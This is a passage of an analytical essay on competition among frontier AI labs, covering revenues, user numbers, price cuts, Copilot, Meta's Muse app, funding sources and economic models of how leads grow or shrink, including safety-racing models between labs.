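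Anthropic's annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to Tech Brew's *the underdog era*. In May it also raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Sales at the May rate would come to about $11.8 billion a quarter. That would have covered the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, but perhaps not salaries and other costs as well.

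A large audience is not enough to start the loop. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users, but Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue because businesses were buying Claude. OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion that year. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports that by December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, including business seats, or about one in twelve.

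Investors can also keep a lab going while it loses ground. In May, two months after OpenAI reported a $122 billion funding round, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the company as playing catch-up with Anthropic.

### Customers who use several models

A software company that uses a model through an API can often switch suppliers by editing a few lines of code, though it still has to adjust its prompts, repeat its tests and get security approval. None of this takes as long as replacing a database or an accounting system, so many customers pay several labs at once and send each task to the model that suits it.

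Microsoft has built that choice into Copilot, its AI assistant. Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that 90% of Copilot queries in the third quarter of 2026 used an automatic mode that picks among several models. Chief executive Satya Nadella said this makes models compete for every task. Microsoft benefits from this competition because it buys most of its models from others. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI software, the number of customers using more than one model grew fivefold in a year and revenue from open-source models grew tenfold. Microsoft gave only growth rates, and the starting numbers may have been small.

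Office workers are spreading their time across more AI tools too. *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate?* (TechRadar, 2026) summarises an analysis of more than 50,000 users by the time-tracking company DeskTime. ChatGPT's share of the time they spent on AI tools fell from 99.9% in 2023 to 74.7% in the first four months of 2026, when Gemini had 14.4% and Claude 8.6%. But total time on AI tools nearly tripled in each of the two years after 2023. If it was about nine times as high by early 2026, time spent on ChatGPT had still grown almost sevenfold. Its rivals mostly gained from new use, which is easier to win than use that is already habitual. DeskTime is a single tracking service, so its users may not be typical.

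Labs try to keep customers by selling finished products as well as access to a model. A customer who has set up Claude Code for a team, or whose chatbot remembers years of conversations, has more to lose by leaving. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in May that products mattered much more to Anthropic than they had a year earlier, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Even so, many developers quickly took up Codex once OpenAI improved it.

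### The price cuts of July 2026

Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot released Muse Spark 1.1, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3 within eight or nine days of each other in July 2026, all at low prices. Big Technology writes that Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and was competitive with it on coding benchmarks. Muse Spark 1.1 matched Opus 4.8 on some tests for a fraction of the price. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 openly, which would let any cloud company sell it and could push prices down further, but the model's size made it expensive to run.

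Lower prices weaken the loop because they reduce what a lab can spend on its next model. A lab that charges $10 for work that costs it $1 to serve has a 90% margin, which the investor Gavin Baker associates with a market of two or three dominant labs. If competition halves the price, the lab's gross profit falls from $9 to $4, and it has to sell 2.25 times as much, using 2.25 times as many chips, to fund the same research.

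The price cuts also hurt independent followers. Meta can sell cheaply because advertising covers its costs, and SpaceXAI's parent earns money from renting out compute. A start-up that matches their prices has only its investors to cover the loss. A price war therefore reduces the leaders' revenue without increasing revenue at the labs that need it most.

Customers have not all moved to the cheapest model. Second Thoughts noted in the spring that Chinese companies offered steep discounts but seemed to capture little of the market. The essay gave several possible reasons, including weaker performance in real work, bias against Chinese models and lack of awareness, but did not choose between them. List prices can also mislead, because a model that uses more tokens costs more per task, as Muse Spark 1.3 did.

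The leaders have responded with cheaper models of their own. OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of GPT-6.1 Astra's price and described it as almost as capable, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Leaders can make such versions quickly, so a follower's price advantage may not last long.

### ChatGPT's lead and Google's reach

ChatGPT attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch in November 2022, before any rival had a comparable product. Google was late, but it could show its chatbot to people who already used Search, Chrome, Gmail and Android.

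| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 500 million | 350 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | 450 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| July 2026 | nearly 1 billion | 950 million |
| October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |

The 2025 Gemini figures come from Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025), and the latest from Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). TVN24 notes that the two columns are not directly comparable. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but, in most weeks, not as a weekly one, so Gemini is further behind than it appears in the table.

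The trend is still informative because each company kept counting users in the same way. Gemini grew by 86% between March and October 2025, while ChatGPT grew by 60%. Google credited part of Gemini's growth to Nano Banana, an image generator that spread widely online. Over the following year the two apps grew at almost the same rate, 54% and 50%. Gemini had nearly caught up on these figures in July 2026, but ChatGPT then added more than 200 million users in about three months.

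Google also put Gemini into products that people already used. In January 2026 it made Gemini 3 the default model for the AI summaries in Search, added a Gemini sidebar to Chrome and used the model to summarise Gmail threads, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). By July more than a billion people a month were using AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

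This reach probably protected Google while its models were behind. The app gained 300 million users between October 2025 and July 2026. Some of them joined while Gemini 3 Pro was in the lead, so reach doesn't explain all of the growth. Search revenue also kept growing, by 12% in the third quarter, which gave Google time to finish Gemini 4.

### Copilot: reach without matching use

Microsoft should have had a similar advantage. Companies pay for more than 450 million seats of its office software, and it can place Copilot inside Word, Excel and Outlook. By January 2026 it had sold 15 million Copilot seats, about 3% of that base, according to *Microsoft's pivotal AI product is running into big problems*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

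Many people who had Copilot preferred another chatbot. The research firm Recon Analytics surveyed more than 150,000 people in the United States and found that the share of Copilot subscribers who used it as their main chatbot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in late January 2026. Over the same months, Gemini's share rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, according to Futurism's *Microsoft's AI Efforts Are Faceplanting*. Analysts at Citi found that some companies used only about 10% of the seats they had paid for. Customers complained about a confusing range of Copilots that did not work well together.

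Being the default affects which AI tools people use. In *Captive at Work, Adopted at Home*, PYMNTS surveyed American consumers and found that 78% of workers whose employer provides or requires an AI tool also use it for personal tasks. But Webster (2026), in *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, reports that the ranking of tools changes completely when workers can choose. An employer can get people to try a product, but they may keep using it only because nothing else is available.

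Microsoft improved Copilot partly by buying better models. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'*, summarises a report that customers were complaining in the summer of 2025 about bugs and poor results in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, now head of Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, although Microsoft was a close partner of OpenAI. Lamanna recalled that the idea was "heresy" at the time.

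Paid Copilot seats passed 20 million by April 2026, The Decoder reported, and by the third quarter daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft did not publish a new total, so Copilot could still be far behind ChatGPT. In November, *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*, by Holmes, described internal Microsoft figures on people using Claude directly inside Office. Microsoft has an interest in that comparison, but it fits the other evidence. Microsoft's reach became more useful once the product was better, and much of the improvement came from other companies' models.

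### The Muse app

Meta had also reached a billion people a month with its assistant, Meta AI, without making it a serious rival to ChatGPT. On September 8, 2026, it released Muse, an app whose agents carry out everyday tasks such as ordering groceries and booking travel. By September 18, Muse had replaced ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*). Three days later it was first in both the Apple and Google stores, according to The Business Times' *Meta's new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*, and The Irish Times reported in mid-October that it was still first.

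The older Meta AI app is a rough comparison for Muse, because Meta could promote both products to the same users. Muse had 902,000 downloads in its first six days, only 17% more than Meta AI's 773,000. By late October, Muse had 10.9 million downloads, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. ChatGPT's app took 123 days to reach 10 million. Meta's promotion may explain the first week, but the later growth probably came more from an agent that could do things the old app could not.

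Muse succeeded even though Meta's models were still slightly behind the leaders' when the app came out. OpenAI released its competing agent, Dots, weeks later and only to customers on expensive plans. A follower can take the lead in a new kind of product if its model is good enough and the leaders are slow or charge too much.

Chart positions depend heavily on recent downloads, so they exaggerate Muse's size. In late October Muse had just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said about 25% of users were active each day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. That is roughly 2.5 million people, a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience.

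Muse also costs Meta more than it earns. Most people use it for free, and each agent needs a lot of compute, so Meta wants to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that Meta expects its AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027, partly from fees on purchases. A Deutsche Bank analyst estimated Muse's 2030 revenue at between $2.4 billion and $36 billion, a range too wide to be much use. Amazon has blocked Muse's agents from shopping on its site, and some employers restrict them for security reasons.

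### Who pays for a follower

A lab that has fallen behind can survive without enough customer revenue to fund its next models if someone else keeps paying. The amounts below are not directly comparable, because capital spending also pays for data centres that serve other businesses and outside customers.

| Developer | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors, March 2026 | $122 billion |
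| Anthropic | Investors, May 2026 | $65 billion |
| Google | Alphabet's capital spending, 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | Its own capital spending, 2026 | $135–145 billion |

Alphabet, Google's parent, is starting to invest more cash than its business generates. In the third quarter of 2026 it generated $42.3 billion and invested $51.4 billion, a shortfall of about $9 billion, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). Its shares fell by about 8% after it reported these results, although cloud revenue had doubled. Alphabet still expects to invest more than $300 billion in 2027.

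How long a company can keep spending to catch up depends partly on who controls it. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could keep spending after Llama 4 whatever other shareholders thought. In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of nonvoting shares to help pay for its AI expansion, which lets it raise money without weakening his control. Investors also became more supportive once Meta had a popular product. Its shares rose 11% on September 21, after the product spent the weekend at the top of the charts.

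Musk's xAI gained a parent willing to wait for returns when it merged with SpaceX. The merged company was valued at about $1.25 trillion, compared with $800 billion for SpaceX alone the year before. Inflection AI had no such parent. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023, more than Anthropic had raised by that spring, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Inflection had not found a way to fund its next model from its chatbot, and its investors did not fund another attempt at the frontier.

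### Companies that chose another route

Apple decided to license a model from Google. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom version of Gemini to improve Siri, and the two companies confirmed a multi-year partnership in January 2026. The fee is about half a percent of what Alphabet will invest in 2026. Apple can offer the improved Siri on a huge number of iPhones and could change suppliers later, but until then it depends on Google's progress. In late October, The Daily Upside wrote that the revamped Siri still lacked many of Muse's abilities.

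Microsoft makes some of its own models but mostly sells other companies' models and the software around them. Its revenue grew 19% in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue from its Azure cloud grew 48%. The strategy is working financially, though Microsoft still buys frontier models instead of making its own.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main compute suppliers, so it gains when Claude does well. On December 1, 2026, it also released Ergo, a cheap open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, from the newsletter The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo also trailed another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on two coding tests.

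A model like Ergo can still take business from the leaders. Suppose a task costs $1 with Opus 5.5 and 10 cents with Ergo. A customer who tries Ergo first and sends only its failures to Opus 5.5 pays

$0.10 + 35% × $1 = $0.45

per task, less than half the price of using Opus 5.5 for everything, and solves at least as many tasks. Anthropic's income from that customer falls from $1 per task to 35 cents. The method works only if the customer can recognise a failure cheaply, for example by running software tests. It would be much less useful for legal advice.

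Mistral, based in Paris, trains its own models and often publishes the weights, which appeals to European companies and governments that want to run AI on their own computers. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. Mistral is not among the leading labs, and DeskTime's data show no meaningful use of it in offices. It can do well without catching up if enough customers care more about control than about getting the best performance.

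Some new labs raised large sums before they had anything to sell. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence (SSI), co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, each raised about $2 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2 billion would rent about 114,000 H100s for a year if a lab spent all of it on compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 15 times that much compute.

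These labs make more sense as bets on a new method than as attempts to repeat the leaders' work. Sutskever said in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will end". Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own lab, calls language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. If one of these labs finds a better method, its head start will be valuable, but according to Second Thoughts the current leaders would be at least as likely to adopt the idea. Thinking Machines' first product, in October 2025, was a service for customising existing open-weight models. Neither Thinking Machines nor SSI was among the main frontier developers by December 2026, and both had lost prominent staff, including SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, whom Meta hired a few months after SSI's funding round.

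### Three forecasts that the field had closed

In 2023 TechCrunch obtained an investor presentation in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) quotes Anthropic's prediction that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was then a follower, raising money at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and had good reason to persuade investors to act quickly.

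The presentation underestimated how much leaders would spend. It planned a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, but by 2025 Grok 4 had used about 50 times as many. The presentation's main prediction is not fully settled because the "subsequent cycles" have only begun, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the best models of 2025 and still held the top positions in December 2026. But Meta came within two points of the leader in October 2026, after having one of the weakest years of any large lab in 2025.

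Sequoia Capital's 2025 essay *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* says that a year earlier the field seemed to have narrowed to five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They had GPT-4-level models and enough capital to continue. Sequoia thought this had already changed, because SSI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek were competing on talent instead of scale.

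The list has held up well for the United States. The same five labs were still the leading American developers in December 2026, ahead of the new American entrants. The list's obvious mistake was leaving out China. In July 2026 Moonshot's best model scored higher than SpaceXAI's and Meta's on the Intelligence Index, although Moonshot had less capital than any of the finalists.

The most recent forecast failed the fastest. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts wrote that Meta had never made a cutting-edge general-purpose model and that there was "no obvious reason to believe they will". Meta had already released Muse Spark, which was within about five points of the best model on Epoch's index, and in October Muse Wonder Full brought Meta near the top of the Intelligence Index. The essay also dismissed xAI, which came close to the leaders in August.

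Second Thoughts' more cautious prediction was that OpenAI or Anthropic would keep the lead for at least the next few years. Google took the lead only briefly, in the autumn, and Meta had fallen far behind by late November. The essay dismissed Meta too quickly, because Meta had a poor record but could afford to try again. It may still be right about who keeps the lead.

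## Models of when a lead shrinks and when it grows

In 2023 Anthropic predicted that nobody would be able to catch the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026. That forecast assumed a lead grows by itself. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether leads do grow, at first by modelling patent races. In their models a small lead can be decisive or worth almost nothing, depending on what the follower can see, whether it can jump ahead and what second place is worth.

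### When a follower gives up

In 1983 Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole asked when a patent race stays competitive and when it turns into a monopoly. In their model, two firms spend money to get closer to a discovery, and the first to reach it takes the whole prize. If each firm sees exactly how far the other has got, and progress depends only on spending, then an arbitrarily small head start is enough to win. Whenever the follower speeds up, the leader notices and speeds up just as much. The follower would spend money and win nothing, so it quits, and the leader can then slow to whatever pace is cheapest.

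A firm that is slightly behind keeps racing if it has some way to overtake the leader, though one that is far behind may still quit. The follower might work unseen and get in front before the leader can react, or it might make a lucky discovery that lets it skip ahead. If the prize is worth $10 billion and the rest of the race costs $2 billion, the follower needs at least a 20% chance of winning to justify staying in. With no way to overtake, its chance is zero. If a possible breakthrough raises the chance to 30%, staying in is worth $1 billion on average.

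Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987) modeled a race in which every step is uncertain and both firms can adjust their effort along the way. The leader works harder than the follower because it is closer to the prize and each step is worth more to it. Both work hardest when they are close together. A lead therefore tends to grow on average, though luck can reverse it.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) model a race with no finish line, in which two firms compete indefinitely and each firm's profit depends on the current gap between them. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits. Suppose each firm earns 3 when they are level, for a total of 6, while a firm with a wide lead earns 10 and its rival earns nothing. The leader gains 7 by pulling away, but the follower gains only 3 by drawing level, so the leader has more reason to spend and the gap tends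 to grow. Other effects, such as the cost of effort, can push the gap the other way.

Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2005) modeled how the strength of competition affects innovation. In their model, fierce competition makes firms that are level with each other innovate more, because each wants to escape the competition by pulling ahead. It makes a laggard innovate less, because catching up would earn it only a share of thin profits. They found in British patent data that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

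### Which assumptions fit AI labs

| Assumption in the simplest patent race | Fit with AI labs |
|---|---|
| The winner takes the whole prize | Poor. Several labs earn billions at once, and many customers use more than one model |
| Each firm sees the other's progress | Partial. Labs see released models but not those that rivals keep in-house |
| Progress comes in small, steady steps | Poor. Reasoning models gave labs a large gain within months |
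| A firm learns only from its own work | Poor. Followers read papers, download open models and distil closed ones |
| A firm races only for the prize | Good for start-ups, poor for Meta and Google, which can use a strong model in businesses they already own |

Most of these mismatches favor the follower, especially the payoff for second place. If the runner-up in the $10 billion race could still earn $3 billion, a follower with no chance of winning would gain $1 billion by staying in.

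Some trailing labs still get discouraged. Inflection AI stopped trying to build frontier models in 2024, and Apple decided to license one. Meta instead spent more after Llama 4. The July 2026 price cuts are closer to Aghion and colleagues' case, because they reduced what a trailing start-up could expect to earn by catching up. The leaders outspend the followers, as Harris and Vickers' model predicts, but they also have more revenue, so this is weak evidence for the model.

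### RAND's model of two economies

Patent-race models concentrate on how much effort firms choose to make. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, concentrates on feedback instead. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI that can fully replace human labour. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h):

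change in x = φ + λₓ·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

Here y is the income gap, which depends on technology, deployment and capital. All the gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the economies are level and 0.5 means the leader is about 65% ahead.

| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
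| λₓ | The technology gap's effect on itself: negative if knowledge spreads to the follower, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | Learning from use, which improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Wider deployment because the technology is better | 0 to 1 |
| λ_z | Fading of the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | A brake on deployment that exceeds the available hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
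| μ | Extra income that the leader invests in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λ_h | Fading of the hardware gap as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.1 |

The expression min(z, h) means that an economy learns only from AI it has the hardware to run.

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma drew each one at random from its range and followed the gaps for 20 years. The study covers 4,000 runs, 500 for each combination of a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with capital that adjusts quickly or slowly. In each group, between 20% and 24% of the runs converged. Overall, 79% diverged. In about half of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower. Another 28% diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

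A longer head start barely changed the share of runs that diverged, but it made the divergence more extreme. With fast-adjusting capital, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a 3-month head start, compared with 62% after a 24-month one.

The 79% depends heavily on the range assumed for λₓ, so it is not an estimate of how likely divergence is. Any positive λₓ makes the gap grow, and five-eighths of the range is positive, so about 63% of runs would diverge whatever the other values were. A little under half of the remaining runs, in which knowledge spreads to the follower, also diverged. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λₓ. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the spread of knowledge, which is the subject of the next section.

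More surprisingly, 82 runs reached a 100-fold gap without this effect. In 80 of them, the leader spent its higher income on hardware, used it to run more AI and learned from that use. A hardware shortage therefore doesn't necessarily protect the follower. It slows the leader at first, but the leader can afford to relieve its shortage sooner.

Sytsma's model describes countries or blocs, though its terms translate fairly easily to companies. Technology becomes model quality, deployment becomes usage, and μ becomes the commercial loop in which revenue pays for compute. But a company can raise money from investors, hire a rival's researchers or go out of business. It can also rent chips to a competitor, as SpaceX does to Anthropic, so the follower's hardware helps the leader. Sytsma based some of the parameter ranges on national evidence, such as how fast people bought smartphones, so the model's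 structure is more useful for labs than its numbers.

The model also keeps the strength of every feedback constant, however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap would stop growing at some large but finite size. Faster catch-up at wider gaps seems realistic for AI labs, since a lab that is far behind has more to copy.

### Two gaps that feed each other

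The two-variable version shows how convergence turns into divergence. Leave out hardware and the head start, and let x be the gap in model quality and z the gap in usage:

change in x = −a·x + b·z

change in z = c·x − d·z

The decay rates a and d measure how fast each gap would close by itself. The cross-effect b is how much extra usage improves the leader's model, and c is how much a better model increases its usage. Suppose usage has settled, so that z = (c ÷ d)·x. The quality gap then changes by (b·c ÷ d − a)·x, which is negative only if

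a × d > b × c.

The system converges if the product of the decay rates exceeds the product of the cross-effects. RAND's model has the same condition when hardware is plentiful and λₓ is negative.

In the example below, both gaps start at 10 points, and the yearly decay rates are 0.3 and 0.2, with a product of 0.06. With cross-effects of 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.02, below 0.06, so the gaps shrink. Raising the effect of usage on quality from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the product of the cross-effects to 0.08, above 0.06, so the gaps grow.

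| Year | Quality gap, b = 0.1 | Usage gap, b = 0.1 | Quality gap, b = 0.4 | Usage gap, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 23.4 | 19.7 |

Although each gap would vanish in isolation, the gaps can grow when they interact, doubling about every 19 years in the long run. A quality gap that widens by 0.9 points in a year would be hard to detect on an index whose scores can move by two points when Epoch AI refits them. A few years of data on AI labs aren't enough to reliably distinguish a slowly widening gap from a stable one. Published gains from user feedback have been small, which suggests that b is modest for now.

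A converging system does not have to bring the follower level. Suppose the leader also gains f extra points a year from a lasting advantage, such as more compute. The quality gap then settles at

f × d ÷ (a × d − b × c).

With f = 1 and the first set of values, the gap settles at 5 points. If b rises from 0.1 to 0.25, which is still low enough for the gap to converge, it settles at 20. A steady gap may be the best simple description of the Chinese labs, which have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. In that case, knowledge spreads fast enough to stop the gap from growing, but the American labs' extra compute keeps it from closing.

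### Do developers improve more where they trail?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines whether developers catch up with rivals in LMArena's ratings, which are based on user votes. It covers 12 developers that had replaced their top-rated model at least four times. For each of 106 replacements, it measures how far the old model had trailed the best rival in eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing, and how much the new model improved. It controls for each developer's usual improvement in a category and for industry-wide changes in each quarter.

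Developers improved more where they trailed. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement (a coefficient of 0.48), and the coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Because the coefficient compares larger gaps with smaller ones and the leaders also improve, it doesn't mean that a developer closes 48% of its gap with each release.

The main alternative explanation is regression to the mean. If a model is unusually weak in one category, its successor will probably be closer to the developer's usual level, even if the developer does nothing about the weakness.

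| Category | Old model | Best rival | Gap | New model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,470 | 1,550 | 80 | 1,500 | +30 |
| Maths | 1,530 | 1,550 | 20 | 1,500 | −30 |

The gap and the improvement are both 60 points larger in coding than in maths, so the coefficient is 1, even though the developer is exactly where it usually is.

Raman and colleagues tested whether random variation in the votes could produce their result. They split 116,257 votes at random into two halves, rated the models separately on each half, and found that chance alone gave a coefficient of about 0.10. Correcting the main estimate for this noise lowered it only from 0.487 to 0.480, so measurement error is too small to explain the finding.

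Luck in making the models is harder to rule out. A lab can release a model that really is weak at coding, for example because of poor training data, and then avoid the same mistake in the next one. When Raman and colleagues separated the developer's own old rating from the best rival's, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. A developer whose old model was 10 points below its norm in a category tended to be only about 3.6 points below it with the next one. This return to the norm could reflect deliberate repair, as with Meta's work on office tasks, or luck. The norm is estimated from only about nine releases per developer on average, and with so few releases this method tends to overstate the return.

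The study is therefore good evidence that particular weaknesses don't last, but weaker evidence that trailing developers close their overall gap. The ratings bear more directly on the overall gap, and they show the field moving closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Usage also became less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers (a count weighted by usage) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

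Epoch AI's measurements of the open-weight lag show no such steady narrowing. Both kinds of evidence may be right, because users may not notice the difference between two good chat answers even when the models still differ on long coding tasks. Raman and colleagues prove that gaps disappear in their mathematical model if returns to investment diminish and trailing developers focus enough of their improvement on their weaknesses. Returns may diminish sooner for winning users' votes than for completing a week of engineering work.

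### Catch-up time

Anyone deciding whether a leader can afford to pause needs a different number from the lag: the months it could stop and still be ahead. The economist Li Gan calls this catch-up time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following country. The follower advances through its own research at speed a and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap G each month:

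follower's speed = a + δ × G.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it approaches. The catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δ × G ÷ a) ÷ δ.

Let one unit of capability be what the leader normally gains in a month. A follower that stays six units behind also gains one unit a month. If a = 0.20 and δ = 0.133, it gets 0.2 of that from its own research and 0.8 from the leader.

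| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about 12 months. A follower that learned nothing from the leader and kept its speed would need only six.

Gan's inputs, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of 12 months, are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan used them to calculate what share of the follower's progress must come from the leader. The result is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. No one has measured this share directly.

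The same equation helps explain why followers get close and then stay behind. If the leader keeps moving at speed v, the gap settles at (v − a) ÷ δ, which is six units in the example. Distillation and published methods can bring a late entrant near the frontier, but it has less to copy as the gap closes, so it can pass a moving leader only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

The equation also shows that a lead can grow much more in points than in months. If the leader doubles its speed and nothing else changes, the gap eventually grows from 6 units to about 13.5. The lag rises only from 6 months to 6.8, because the leader now covers each unit in half the time. Something similar may have happened in the autumn of 2026, when the record score on Epoch AI's index was rising at twice its old rate.

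In Gan's full model, which lets compute and research speed grow, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds about three months to the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Stopping distillation would therefore give a leader more time than limiting the growth of a follower's chips. This is partly because of the assumption that the follower relies heavily on learning from the leader, and the difference would be smaller for a lab like Meta with a large research budget.

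### Short leads and safety

A lab whose closest rival needs a year to catch up can spend months testing a dangerous model without losing its lead. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November 2026, so neither could have paused for long without falling behind.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which rivals cut safety to win. Each lab chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The lab with the highest score wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. If the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's and the rival takes no precautions, the leader wins only with a safety level below 0.3, so the chance of disaster is at least 70%. With a lead of more than 1, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

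That is the worst case. The model includes a measure called enmity, and at its highest level a lab considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A lab that would rather see a rival win than see a disaster has less reason to cut safety. Real labs also watch each other and can change speed, rather than making a single choice and waiting for the result.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to improve their capability, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. When the better firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

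If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by pausing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a leader facing a rival that will always race earns 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing throughout, so it races. If it expects the rival to slow down once they are level, it does better by holding back and letting the rival catch up. The two firms then advance together no faster than is safe.

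In that equilibrium, a late entrant gains from the leader's restraint and has no reason to slow down until it catches up. A leader therefore gives up its lead in return for a safer market. The leader may refuse if safety is too far behind, because it would have to wait too long.

This restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their models. If firms release models some time after building them, one firm can race in secret during the delay and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Such delays do happen, as with Claude Mythos Preview. But the theoretical model includes only two firms, and it assumes that development costs them nothing, which leaves out the financial pressure that many followers face.

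### Agreements to slow down

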